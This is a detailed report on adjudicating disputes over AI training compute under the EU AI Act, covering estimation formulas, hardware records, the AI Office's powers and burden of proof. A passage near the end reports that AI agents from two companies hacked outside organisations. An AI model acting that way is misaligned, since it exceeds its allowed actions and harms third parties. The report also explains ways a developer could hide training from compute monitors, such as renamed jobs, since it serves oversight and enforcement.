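# Procedures for adjudicating disputes over AI developers' reported training compute

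## Why declared and metered training compute can differ

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here always means a quantity of operations, unlike the similar abbreviation FLOPS, which means operations per second. Training the largest models takes more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

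The European Union bases some legal duties on training compute, and other governments have done the same or tried to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the usual reasons. Compute tracks a model's capabilities, at least roughly, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Using more compute also costs more, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Outsiders such as cloud companies can in principle check how much was used.

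In practice, developers count their own training compute. A developer reports a figure with its method and assumptions (the declaration), and records from the chips may point to a different figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures and that none had set up an independent technical check. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on these developers since 2 August 2026. No authority appears to have published a decision in a dispute over compute, so any prediction of how one would be resolved has to be based on statute, guidance and cases in neighbouring fields.

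### What a developer must report

Training compute matters at two levels under the EU's AI Act. The lower, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Above that level, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

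Article 51(2) of the Act itself sets the higher level, 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above that level is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider (the Act's word for the company that places the model on the EU market; here, the developer) must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the presumption but must continue to meet these duties while it does so.

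A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will foreseeably meet it, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission expects the first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, since companies have to reserve chips in advance. The notification should give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold sends no notification, but should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists.

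Authorities can obtain a declared figure below the threshold from the provider's technical documentation. Providers of general-purpose models must keep this documentation and hand it over on request, and Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the computational resources used for training. Some providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless their model carries systemic risk, so a dispute involving them could begin without a declared figure.

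The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. They do not seem to have changed since publication. The Danish version of the Commission's publication page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), dates the text 18 July 2025 and lists no revision. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two later dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but reports the same 10^23 criterion. The April date may mark formal adoption, which was to follow translation into all EU languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The July date looks like an error for 18 July 2025.

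The higher threshold has faced more pressure to change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, still listed the EU threshold as 10^25.

### Two formulas

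The European Commission lets providers choose any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

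The architecture-based approach starts from the model. For large language models of the ordinary dense type, where every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments it processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token and makes a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four.

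The two formulas measure slightly different things. N·L·H·U gives all the computation the chips did in the period, useful or not. 6PD gives only the compute an idealised training run would need, so it excludes repeated work, data generation and whatever else ran on the cluster.

The formula that estimates compute from parameter count also fits some models badly. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which pass each token through only part of the network. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight Chinese model, has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token, as its name indicates. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23.

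### What counts

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To assess whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must use the cumulative compute, which is a broader measure. The same model can therefore have two correct figures, and a provider may have calculated the narrower one in good faith when asked for the broader one.

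The European Commission's general rule for the cumulative figure is that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training and fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data (training material that a model has produced) if the data are not publicly accessible, even when some samples are discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. If a developer merges existing models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

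The Commission also lists examples of compute that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- evaluations, safety testing and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output
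- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers
- recomputing activations to save memory

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, and the backward pass needs them again. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them a second time. This adds to the work the chips do, but the model learns nothing extra from it.

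Neither list is complete, and the Commission expects the exclusions to change with the technology. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes model training at the information group Thomson Reuters. In the reinforcement-learning stage of its larger model, 128 chips typically updated the model while another 80 generated the answers it learned from. Other models judged those answers on a separate pool of chips. The generated answers look like non-public synthetic data, so the work on the 80 chips should count. It is less clear whether the judging counts. The exclusion for auxiliary models covers only the compute used to train them, and the general rule seems to include the compute used to run them, but a developer could argue that judging answers is closer to evaluation.

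Whatever the method, the estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. All operations count equally, regardless of their numerical precision.

### Records from the hardware

A hardware record is any log or meter reading that shows what ran on the chips, where and for how long. The most detailed are usually the developer's own job logs, in which the cluster's software records which job occupied which chips and when. Some companies go further, such as Thomson Reuters, which keeps a catalogue described by Chen and colleagues. It links every dataset and every saved version of a model to the job that produced it and to each job that later used it, so Thomson Reuters can trace a released model back to the company's own upstream training runs and datasets.

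Cloud companies hold a second set of records, mostly for billing. Ansari lists the type and number of chips, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth, and rates these records as usable now. Their coverage is incomplete because each cloud company sees only its own machines, and chips that a developer owns and runs itself generate no bills. Electricity meters cover a whole building and can support a rough estimate, but they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation.

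Nvidia's H100 chip also has performance counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power, but engineers built them for debugging, and software with access to the firmware can reach them. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that current chips expose little data that an outsider could trust if the owner were hostile.

Attestation is meant to close part of the gap between declared and metered compute. A chip or server signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, and anyone with the right key can check the signature. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, so it could not be used for any large training run. Nvidia had suggested that its next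 generation would support such jobs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype that signs and fingerprints the records of a training job so that later changes can be detected. So far it handles fairly simple models for tables and images.

None of these records was designed to give a regulator a FLOP total, and meters that would do so are still largely a proposal. Petrie and colleagues want to seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. Ansari says on-chip metering still requires research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips would carry it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes a similar view of most verification methods.

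The newest work does not rely on the chip's own reports. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around the power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the hardware idled, trained models or ran finished ones. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with prohibited training, even when the operator disguised it in one of five ways. This is a strong result for telling training from other work, but the method does not count operations. In a compute dispute, it could support or undermine a claim about when training took place, but the total would have to come from another source.

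### A worked example

Suppose that a developer has trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13.5 trillion tokens. It applies the architecture formula and declares

6 × 100 billion × 13.5 trillion = 8.1×10^24 FLOP,

which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The job logs of its cluster, however, list 8,000 H100 chips running for 50 days at an average hardware utilisation of 38%. Fifty days are 4.32 million seconds, so the hardware formula gives

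8,000 × 4.32 million × 989 trillion × 0.38 ≈ 1.30×10^25 FLOP.

The log total is 60% above the declaration and well over the threshold, but that alone proves little. The developer explains that it recomputed all activations, so the chips ran every forward pass twice. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, so the repetition accounts for 2 × 100 billion × 13.5 trillion, or 2.7×10^24 FLOP, which the guidelines exclude. That leaves about 2.2×10^24 FLOP of the gap unexplained.

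| Part of the log total | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes (6PD) | 8.1×10^24 | Yes |
| Recomputed activations (2PD) | 2.7×10^24 | No |
| Remainder | 2.2×10^24 | Depends on what the jobs were |
| Total | 1.30×10^25 | |

If the remainder was used to generate non-public synthetic data for this model, it counts, and the total rises to 1.03×10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold. If it was used for failed experiments that yielded only knowledge, the total stays at 8.1×10^24 FLOP and the developer was right.

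The 30% margin around a declaration of 8.1×10^24 FLOP runs from about 5.7×10^24 to 1.05×10^25, so even the higher total falls within it. The developer may therefore have estimated as carefully as the Commission asks and still have a model over the threshold, because the margin applies to the estimate, while Article 51(2) refers to the compute actually used.

### Four kinds of dispute

A gap of this sort can come from four different disagreements, and they call for different evidence.

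In a dispute over measurement, the parties disagree about how many operations the chips carried out. The most likely cause is the utilisation figure. In common monitoring tools, "GPU utilisation" means the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, which can exceed 90% while the chip performs well under half of its peak operations. Using 95% in the formula above would give 3.2×10^25 FLOP. An error of one percentage point can also matter. At 37% utilisation instead of 38%, the log total after recomputation drops to 9.9×10^24, and the model stays below the threshold even if every remaining operation went into synthetic data. The parties may also disagree about peak speed, since Nvidia rates the H100 about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic behind the 989 trillion figure, and a developer may mix the two in one run. Engineers can resolve most of these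 disagreements with more detailed logs.

Even with perfect logs, the parties can disagree about what legally counts. Both sides may agree that certain jobs generated synthetic data and that those jobs took 2.2×10^24 FLOP. The guidelines include discarded samples, but they exclude failed experiments in data generation whose results the developer discards. All of the compute therefore counts if the developer kept a tenth of the output and trained on it, but none counts if it discarded everything. The guidelines give no rule for intermediate cases, such as a batch that the developer rejected but used to tune the next one. The Commission also sets no date by which data must be public to qualify for the exemption for publicly accessible data. A developer might therefore try to lower its total by publishing the dataset afterwards, though whether that would work is an open question.

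Sometimes the parties agree on what a job did but dispute which model it belonged to. The developer in the example might accept that the 2.2×10^24 FLOP produced useful synthetic data but say that the data went into a smaller sister model. A catalogue like the one at Thomson Reuters could quickly confirm or refute this, unlike a bare list of chips and hours. The European Commission has limited such disputes by treating a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, so a provider cannot restart the count by presenting its own later fine-tuning as a new model. Under a separate rule, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if, as a general guide, the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. It is less clear how to count synthetic data used to train two models. Read literally, the rule on synthetic data would add all the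 compute used to generate the data to both models' totals.

Finally, the records may be false. In the three disputes above, the parties can argue from the same logs, but here experts have to test whether the logs are genuine before applying any formula. A developer could delete jobs, leave out a cluster or buy part of its compute from a second cloud company whose bills nobody has asked for. Independent sensors help only if someone set them up honestly. Kimpson found that an operator who trains a model while the monitor is still learning what permitted work looks like can later hide training from it without raising an alarm. The easiest falsification may be to change the names of jobs, which the developer chooses itself. If it relabels data generation as a failed experiment, 2.2×10^24 FLOP drop out of the count while every chip-hour in the log remains correct.

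## How the EU AI Office obtains a developer's records

A renamed job can't be detected from the totals alone, so a dispute over compute has to start with someone who knows more or with an authority that can demand the details. In the EU that authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. National regulators cannot decide such a case, because the Commission has exclusive competence over these models, as the recitals of *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, confirm.

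Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the Commission fact-finding powers over models, which it can use in stages, from a structured dialogue and a formal request for information to access to the model itself. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation for model evaluations and fining cases, lets it use these powers before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed many parts of the Act, but the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* shows no amendments between Articles 77 and 95, so Articles 91 and 92 keep their 2024 wording.

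Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to a guide to the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Early disputes are therefore more likely to concern newer models.

### How a discrepancy comes to light

Several groups can bring problems to the AI Office, including downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on someone else's model), which can complain to it directly. They receive technical documentation from the developer, but Annex XII of the Act, which lists its required contents, does not mention training compute. So a downstream provider would rarely know enough to challenge the reported figure.

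National market surveillance authorities, which police AI systems in each member state, can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it. Members of the public can complain to these authorities. The Future of Life Institute argues that a complaint could be about a model as well as a system, though no authority or court has confirmed this.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can issue a "qualified alert", which suits compute disputes better. It can do so when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A simple majority of the panel must support the alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. In the worked example, however, the panel would probably see nothing wrong, because an outside expert who applied the architecture formula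 would get exactly the figure the developer declared.

Insiders are the remaining source of information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, alongside a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report infringements. An engineer who scheduled the data-generation jobs could say which cluster they ran on, when, and under what names. The AI Office would still have to establish the number of operations, but it could use these details to make a specific request for records, which EU courts treat more favorably than a sweeping one.

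### Voluntary contact and structured dialogue

The Commission can write to a developer and ask for records without first meeting any legal condition. The request has no required form, and the developer can decline to hand over documents. Declining carries some risk, because Article 53(3) obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission when it exercises its powers. The Future of Life Institute thinks it highly plausible that the Commission could fine a breach of that duty.

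Informal contact has already affected who gets a formal request. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some providers had received no request about safety because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. On copyright, the Commission approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

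The next step up is a structured dialogue, which the AI Office may start before it sends a request. Article 91 sets no trigger, agenda or time limit for the dialogue, and no penalty for a provider that declines to take part, according to Springlex's online copy of the provision, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). Article 92 provides for a second dialogue before the Commission requests access to a model. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the second dialogue is meant to gather information about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and risk procedures.

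In a compute dispute, a dialogue could save both sides a lot of work. The developer could explain which logs exist, what their fields mean and how its engineers name jobs, and both sides could learn whether they disagree about the measurements or only about which compute to count. An invitation to a dialogue also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine, whether or not the provider accepts.

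### The request for information

The main tool is Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. The Commission does not need to suspect an infringement. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make a request, but the panel must substantiate the need, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

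A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and list the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must reply. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what the lawyers supply, according to the text at Springlex.

The European Commission's procedural regulation requires the Commission to consider the interests of those concerned when it sets a deadline, and allows it to extend the deadline if the provider gives reasons before time runs out. Providers must send files digitally with a qualified electronic signature. A file that is "inoperable or unusable" counts as not received, although the sender gets a chance to correct it. This could affect a developer that sends a database export only its own software can read.

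The regulation also covers information shared in real time or near real time, and lets the Commission decide how and for how long it is shared. This would include live readings from a training run. But the rule governs only how such data reach the Commission, so the duty to supply them would still have to come from the Act.

The consequences for a provider that does not reply are less clear. In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple request" unanswered, but any answer it gives must be correct. The Omnibus uses the same distinction in its new rules for AI systems. Article 91 does not provide for simple requests and obliges the provider to supply the information. Yet the AI Office's first requests to model providers were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reports that the Commission follows up an unanswered request with a second one, and that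 a company risks a fine if it does not answer the second. A developer that ignores the first request therefore probably does not risk a fine until it receives the second, but one that answers the first falsely does.

### Can the AI Office demand raw cluster logs?

The AI Office can very probably request the training logs under Article 91, though no court has ruled on this. The logs bear directly on whether the developer in the worked example reached the threshold, and they are "additional information" in the ordinary sense. The developer could not justify withholding them by arguing that Annex XI requires only a total, because Article 91 also covers information beyond the documentation a provider must already draw up.

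A well-aimed request in that case might ask for:

- the scheduler's record of every job on the cluster during the 50 days, with the number of chips and the start and end times
- the name of each job and any later change to it
- the datasets each job produced and the models later trained on them
- the invoices of every cloud company the developer used in that period

The second and third items matter most, because chip-hours alone cannot show what the disputed jobs were for.

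The Commission would find it harder to defend a request for all of a developer's records. If the monitoring software recorded one reading per chip per minute, 8,000 chips would produce 576 million readings over 50 days for each quantity measured, and many of those readings could concern unrelated work. The job records would be far smaller, and the Commission could ask for detailed readings only where those records left a gap.

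### Access to the model and its infrastructure

Under Article 92 the Commission can evaluate a model and request access to it, either to assess a provider's compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The second ground is awkward in a dispute about the threshold, because the parties disagree about whether the model belongs in that class. The Commission would be safer using the first, which means sending a request for information and being able to explain why the answer was insufficient. It must also consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

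The European Commission requests access by issuing a decision. Under Article 2 of its procedural regulation, the decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit. Access may extend to source code, model weights, internal systems and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's examiners. The provider may object to an expert the Commission appoints but may not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

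In ordinary usage, hosting a model means storing it and running it for users, so "infrastructure used for hosting" may not include the cluster that trained the model. That cluster may have switched to another model months ago, and it may belong to somebody else. Even if the same machines do both jobs, inspecting them today would not reveal what they did last year, so the Commission needs the logs.

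There is a reasonable argument for a wider reading, because the regulation's list only gives examples and the regulation adds that access may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. If an engineer can search the job database, the Commission could claim the same right. But Article 92 refers to access to the *model*, and the Commission cannot enlarge the Act through a regulation that implements it. It is doubtful that a database of old jobs counts among the "elements of the general-purpose AI model". The Commission would do better to request the logs under Article 91 and use Article 92 for what it clearly covers. With the weights, its experts could confirm the number of parameters. If "source code" includes the training code, they could also check whether the developer recomputed its activations.

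### Cloud companies, chip makers and data centres

Article 91 lets the Commission request information only from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The cloud company that rented out the chips and the company that made them have no duty to reply under Article 91. A cloud company that also develops models must answer requests about its own models, but not about a customer's.

The AI Office can ask the developer for its invoices and for a list of every company from which it rented chips, and the developer can be fined for a false answer. But if the developer leaves a cloud company off the list, the AI Office cannot compel that company to produce its bills. The company could volunteer them, but it would then be taken to agree that, if the Commission opened proceedings, the Commission might show them to the developer under the rules on access to the file. That might deter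 a supplier that wants to keep its customer.

Articles 91 and 92 also do not let officials enter a data centre, seal a server room or question staff on the spot. The Commission has such powers in related fields. Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU competition cases, allows it to seek information from any undertaking (broadly, any business) and to inspect business premises. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, it can also question other businesses that may reasonably be aware of information about a suspected infringement, and inspect their premises.

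The Omnibus has given the AI Office comparable powers over some AI *systems*. With some exceptions, the new Article 75a covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

| Power | AI Act: models | AI Act: certain systems | Regulation 1/2003 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information from third parties | No | Only from operators, such as deployers | Yes | Yes |
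| Enter business premises | No | Yes, the operator's premises in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Order a company to keep documents | No express power | Yes | No express power | Yes |

The legislative history makes it hard to argue that a court should read wider powers into Article 91. EU legislators had included the power to request information from third parties in the Digital Services Act two years before they adopted the AI Act. In 2026 they gave the AI Office inspection powers for AI systems without changing the articles on models.

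Article 75a might give the AI Office an indirect way to obtain compute records. Many developers run a chatbot on their own model, and that chatbot could be one of the systems covered. During an inspection, officials may copy any data relevant to their tasks, and the AI Office may use what it collects for the purposes of the whole Regulation, including the rules on models. If officials found compute records while legitimately investigating a chatbot, the Commission would have a fair argument for using them. Using the inspection as a pretext to find those records would be much riskier. In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), a competition case, the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had briefed its inspectors beforehand about a separate suspicion outside the first inspection's subject. The inspection power also applies only within the EU, so officials could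 not use it to inspect a training cluster in the United States.

### How long the records exist

The AI Office's power to request logs is of little use if the provider no longer has them. Annex XI requires a provider to document the compute, the training time and other relevant details of training, but it does not mention the underlying job logs or meter readings. The Act sets a fixed retention period only for the copy of the technical documentation held by a representative in the Union, whom a provider from outside the EU must normally appoint. The representative has to keep that copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. Signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of demonstrating compliance, have also agreed to keep superseded versions of their model documentation for ten years.

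A developer can therefore keep its declared figure on file for ten years but delete the logs that support it after a few weeks. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, or longer if the conduct continues.

Unlike Article 75a, Articles 91 and 92 contain no power to order a model provider to preserve records. The procedural regulation allows urgent interim measures before proceedings open, but only where there is a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The likely deletion of some logs would seldom meet that test. The AI Office's best protection is to send an early request that names the logs, because a developer that then deleted them would be failing to supply what the Commission had asked for.

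### Limits set by the EU courts

The leading cases on information requests come from competition law, but they rest largely on general principles of EU law, so the courts would probably apply similar rules to requests under the AI Act.

In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request for information that the Commission had sent to a cement maker during a cartel investigation. The questionnaire was very long and covered many kinds of information, but the Commission explained its suspicions only briefly, in vague and generic terms. The Court expected more precision because the Commission had already carried out inspections, sent earlier requests and opened proceedings. A request must enable the company to see why the Commission is asking and a court to check whether the information is necessary.

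The formal requirements in Article 91 closely resemble those the Court applied in the cement case. Article 91 is more favourable to the AI Office in one respect, because it allows requests simply to assess compliance, whereas the cement case concerned a suspected infringement. A request to establish whether a named model's cumulative training compute had reached 10^25 FLOP, and by what date, would probably be clear enough. A request for "all records relating to compute" that specified no model or period would be open to the same objection as the cement questionnaire.

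*Orkem* (374/87, 1989) gives companies limited protection against self-incrimination. The Commission may compel a company to state facts and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement, but not to give answers that amount to admitting one. The AI Office could thus ask how many chip-hours a job used, what data it produced and where those data went, but it could not insist that a developer explain why it had disguised the job to stay below the threshold.

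*Meta Platforms Ireland* (T-451/20, 2023) concerned how broad a Commission request for documents can be. The Commission had told Meta to produce internal documents containing specified search terms, and Meta objected that the terms would catch irrelevant and private material. The General Court held that Meta had not shown that the request went beyond what was necessary. It also accepted the Commission's arrangement for sensitive personal documents, under which officials would examine them in a virtual data room with Meta's lawyers present before choosing any for the file. A similar data room might suit cluster logs that mix the disputed jobs with other projects. Meta appealed, so the ruling's current standing depends on the outcome of that appeal.

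A developer cannot withhold an answer on grounds of trade secrecy, since the Commission protects confidential material after receiving it. Advice from independent lawyers has stronger protection in competition cases, but in *Akzo Nobel* (C-550/07 P, 2010) the Court of Justice refused to extend that protection to advice from in-house lawyers. If the same rule applies here, the Commission could obtain a memo from a developer's in-house lawyer on whether to count a batch of synthetic data.

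### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. A Commission spokesman told Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, and that they covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, and that some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Euractiv's account is more detailed, and it fits Mätzler's report that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

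The safety questions covered how developers protect models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor models after release. No public report mentions a request about training compute. However, Mätzler observes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. A provider can hardly do that without estimating its compute, so the questionnaires may have covered compute too.

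In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If this account is right, the Office would probably handle a compute discrepancy in the same order, starting with an informal question.

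The AI Office may not have enough staff to analyse the records it receives. According to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 people work on AI safety. Before the Office's powers began, Christoph considered it badly under-resourced. Christoph also expected companies outside the Code of Practice to receive more requests and to have to answer in more detail. The Omnibus now requires the Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

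A developer in a compute dispute might also try an objection that came out of the agent cases. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing before release outside the AI Office's authority. Training also happens mostly before release, but the argument looks much weaker for training because the Act's duties to document and notify training compute expressly cover that stage.

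## Who has to prove the figure under EU law

Suppose the AI Office has obtained the job logs in the worked example, and nobody can now establish the purpose of jobs that used 2.2×10^24 FLOP. The model's total is 1.03×10^25 FLOP with those jobs included and 8.1×10^24 without them. The burden of proof determines which side loses when a fact like this can't be established, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be to establish it.

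The AI Act has no general rule on who must prove a training compute figure or how strong the evidence must be. Both depend on what the Commission is deciding, so logs that are sufficient for one decision could be too weak for another.

| Question | Who has to prove it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training compute exceed 10^25 FLOP? | The Commission, unless the provider has notified the model | Probably that this is more likely than not |
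| Should a model above the threshold escape systemic-risk status? | The provider | That the model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced models |
| Did the provider commit an infringement that can lead to a fine? | The Commission | The infringement, by precise and consistent evidence, and intent or negligence |

The entries on the threshold and on fines are inferences from other fields of EU law, since no court seems to have applied these provisions yet.

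### Whether the model crossed the threshold

Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, without anyone having to make a decision. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider that notifies the Commission under Article 52 has more or less proved the compute figure for the Commission, because the notification must include information demonstrating that the model meets the requirement.

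The Act has no procedure for a provider to contest the compute count itself. Article 52(2) lets a provider attach arguments to its notification, but those arguments must show that the model presents no systemic risk even though it meets the requirement. A provider that believes its total is below the threshold, at 8.1×10^24 FLOP for example, doesn't notify, and the dispute begins when the Commission disagrees.

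Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative when it "becomes aware" of a model with systemic risk that the provider has not notified. The Commission reads this as covering providers that crossed the threshold without notifying it. The Act doesn't specify how the Commission must become aware or how sure it must be. An EU authority that takes a decision against a company normally has to establish the facts behind it, so the burden of proof should lie with the Commission.

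The standard of proof is probably lower for a designation than for a fine. In *CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P, 2023), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission only had to show that harm to competition was more likely than not. That case concerned a forecast, whereas a compute total is a fact about the past, but a designation is like a merger ban in that neither is a punishment. If the logs and some internal emails made it 60% likely that the disputed jobs produced training data, the Commission could reasonably designate the model but could not fine the developer.

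An alert from the scientific panel does not change this. Under Article 90 the panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it needs only "reason to suspect" a problem, which is enough to start an inquiry but not to prove a compute total. Somewhat oddly, Article 52(4), which covers designating models by criteria other than the threshold, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk at EU level and omits alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. The omission matters little in practice because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

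### Zalando and the users it could not separate

The EU courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about user numbers. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can designate a platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and the platforms count those users themselves.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part of the site is legally an online platform. In February 2023 Zalando published that the whole site had 83.341 million users. Outside sellers accounted for 37% of the value of the goods sold, so Zalando counted only 37% of its users, or 30.836 million, which was below the threshold. The Commission counted all of the site's users and designated the site.

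The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the designation in *Zalando* (T-348/23) on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the decisive reason was that Zalando could not tell which users had seen information from outside sellers, so the Commission was free to treat all 83 million as having seen it. A monthly case digest from the Court of Justice of the European Union adds that a platform may sometimes overestimate its users, for example by counting bots it cannot filter out, but may never underestimate them. The platform has to choose a method reliable enough to prevent underestimates.

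Unexplained compute is a close parallel to *Zalando*. The developer in the example accepts the total in its own logs but wants to exclude part of it. If it cannot show which jobs were failed experiments, the Commission could cite that case to argue that all 2.2×10^24 FLOP count. This seems fair up to a point, because the developer ran the jobs, named them and decided what to do with their output.

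But the presumption about Zalando's users was probably close to the truth. The Digital Services Act counts anyone exposed to a platform's information as a user, and most people who browse a shop that also hosts outside sellers will have seen at least one of those sellers' products. It is much less obvious that an unexplained job on a training cluster produced useful data, since developers run many experiments that fail. The ban on underestimating also came from a recital specific to that Act, while the Commission's guidelines on compute allow an error of 30% in either direction.

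Under the Digital Services Act, a platform's extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation, whereas under the AI Act a developer's extra duties start when its model crosses the threshold. Presuming against the developer would therefore also mean finding that it had been breaking the rules for some time.

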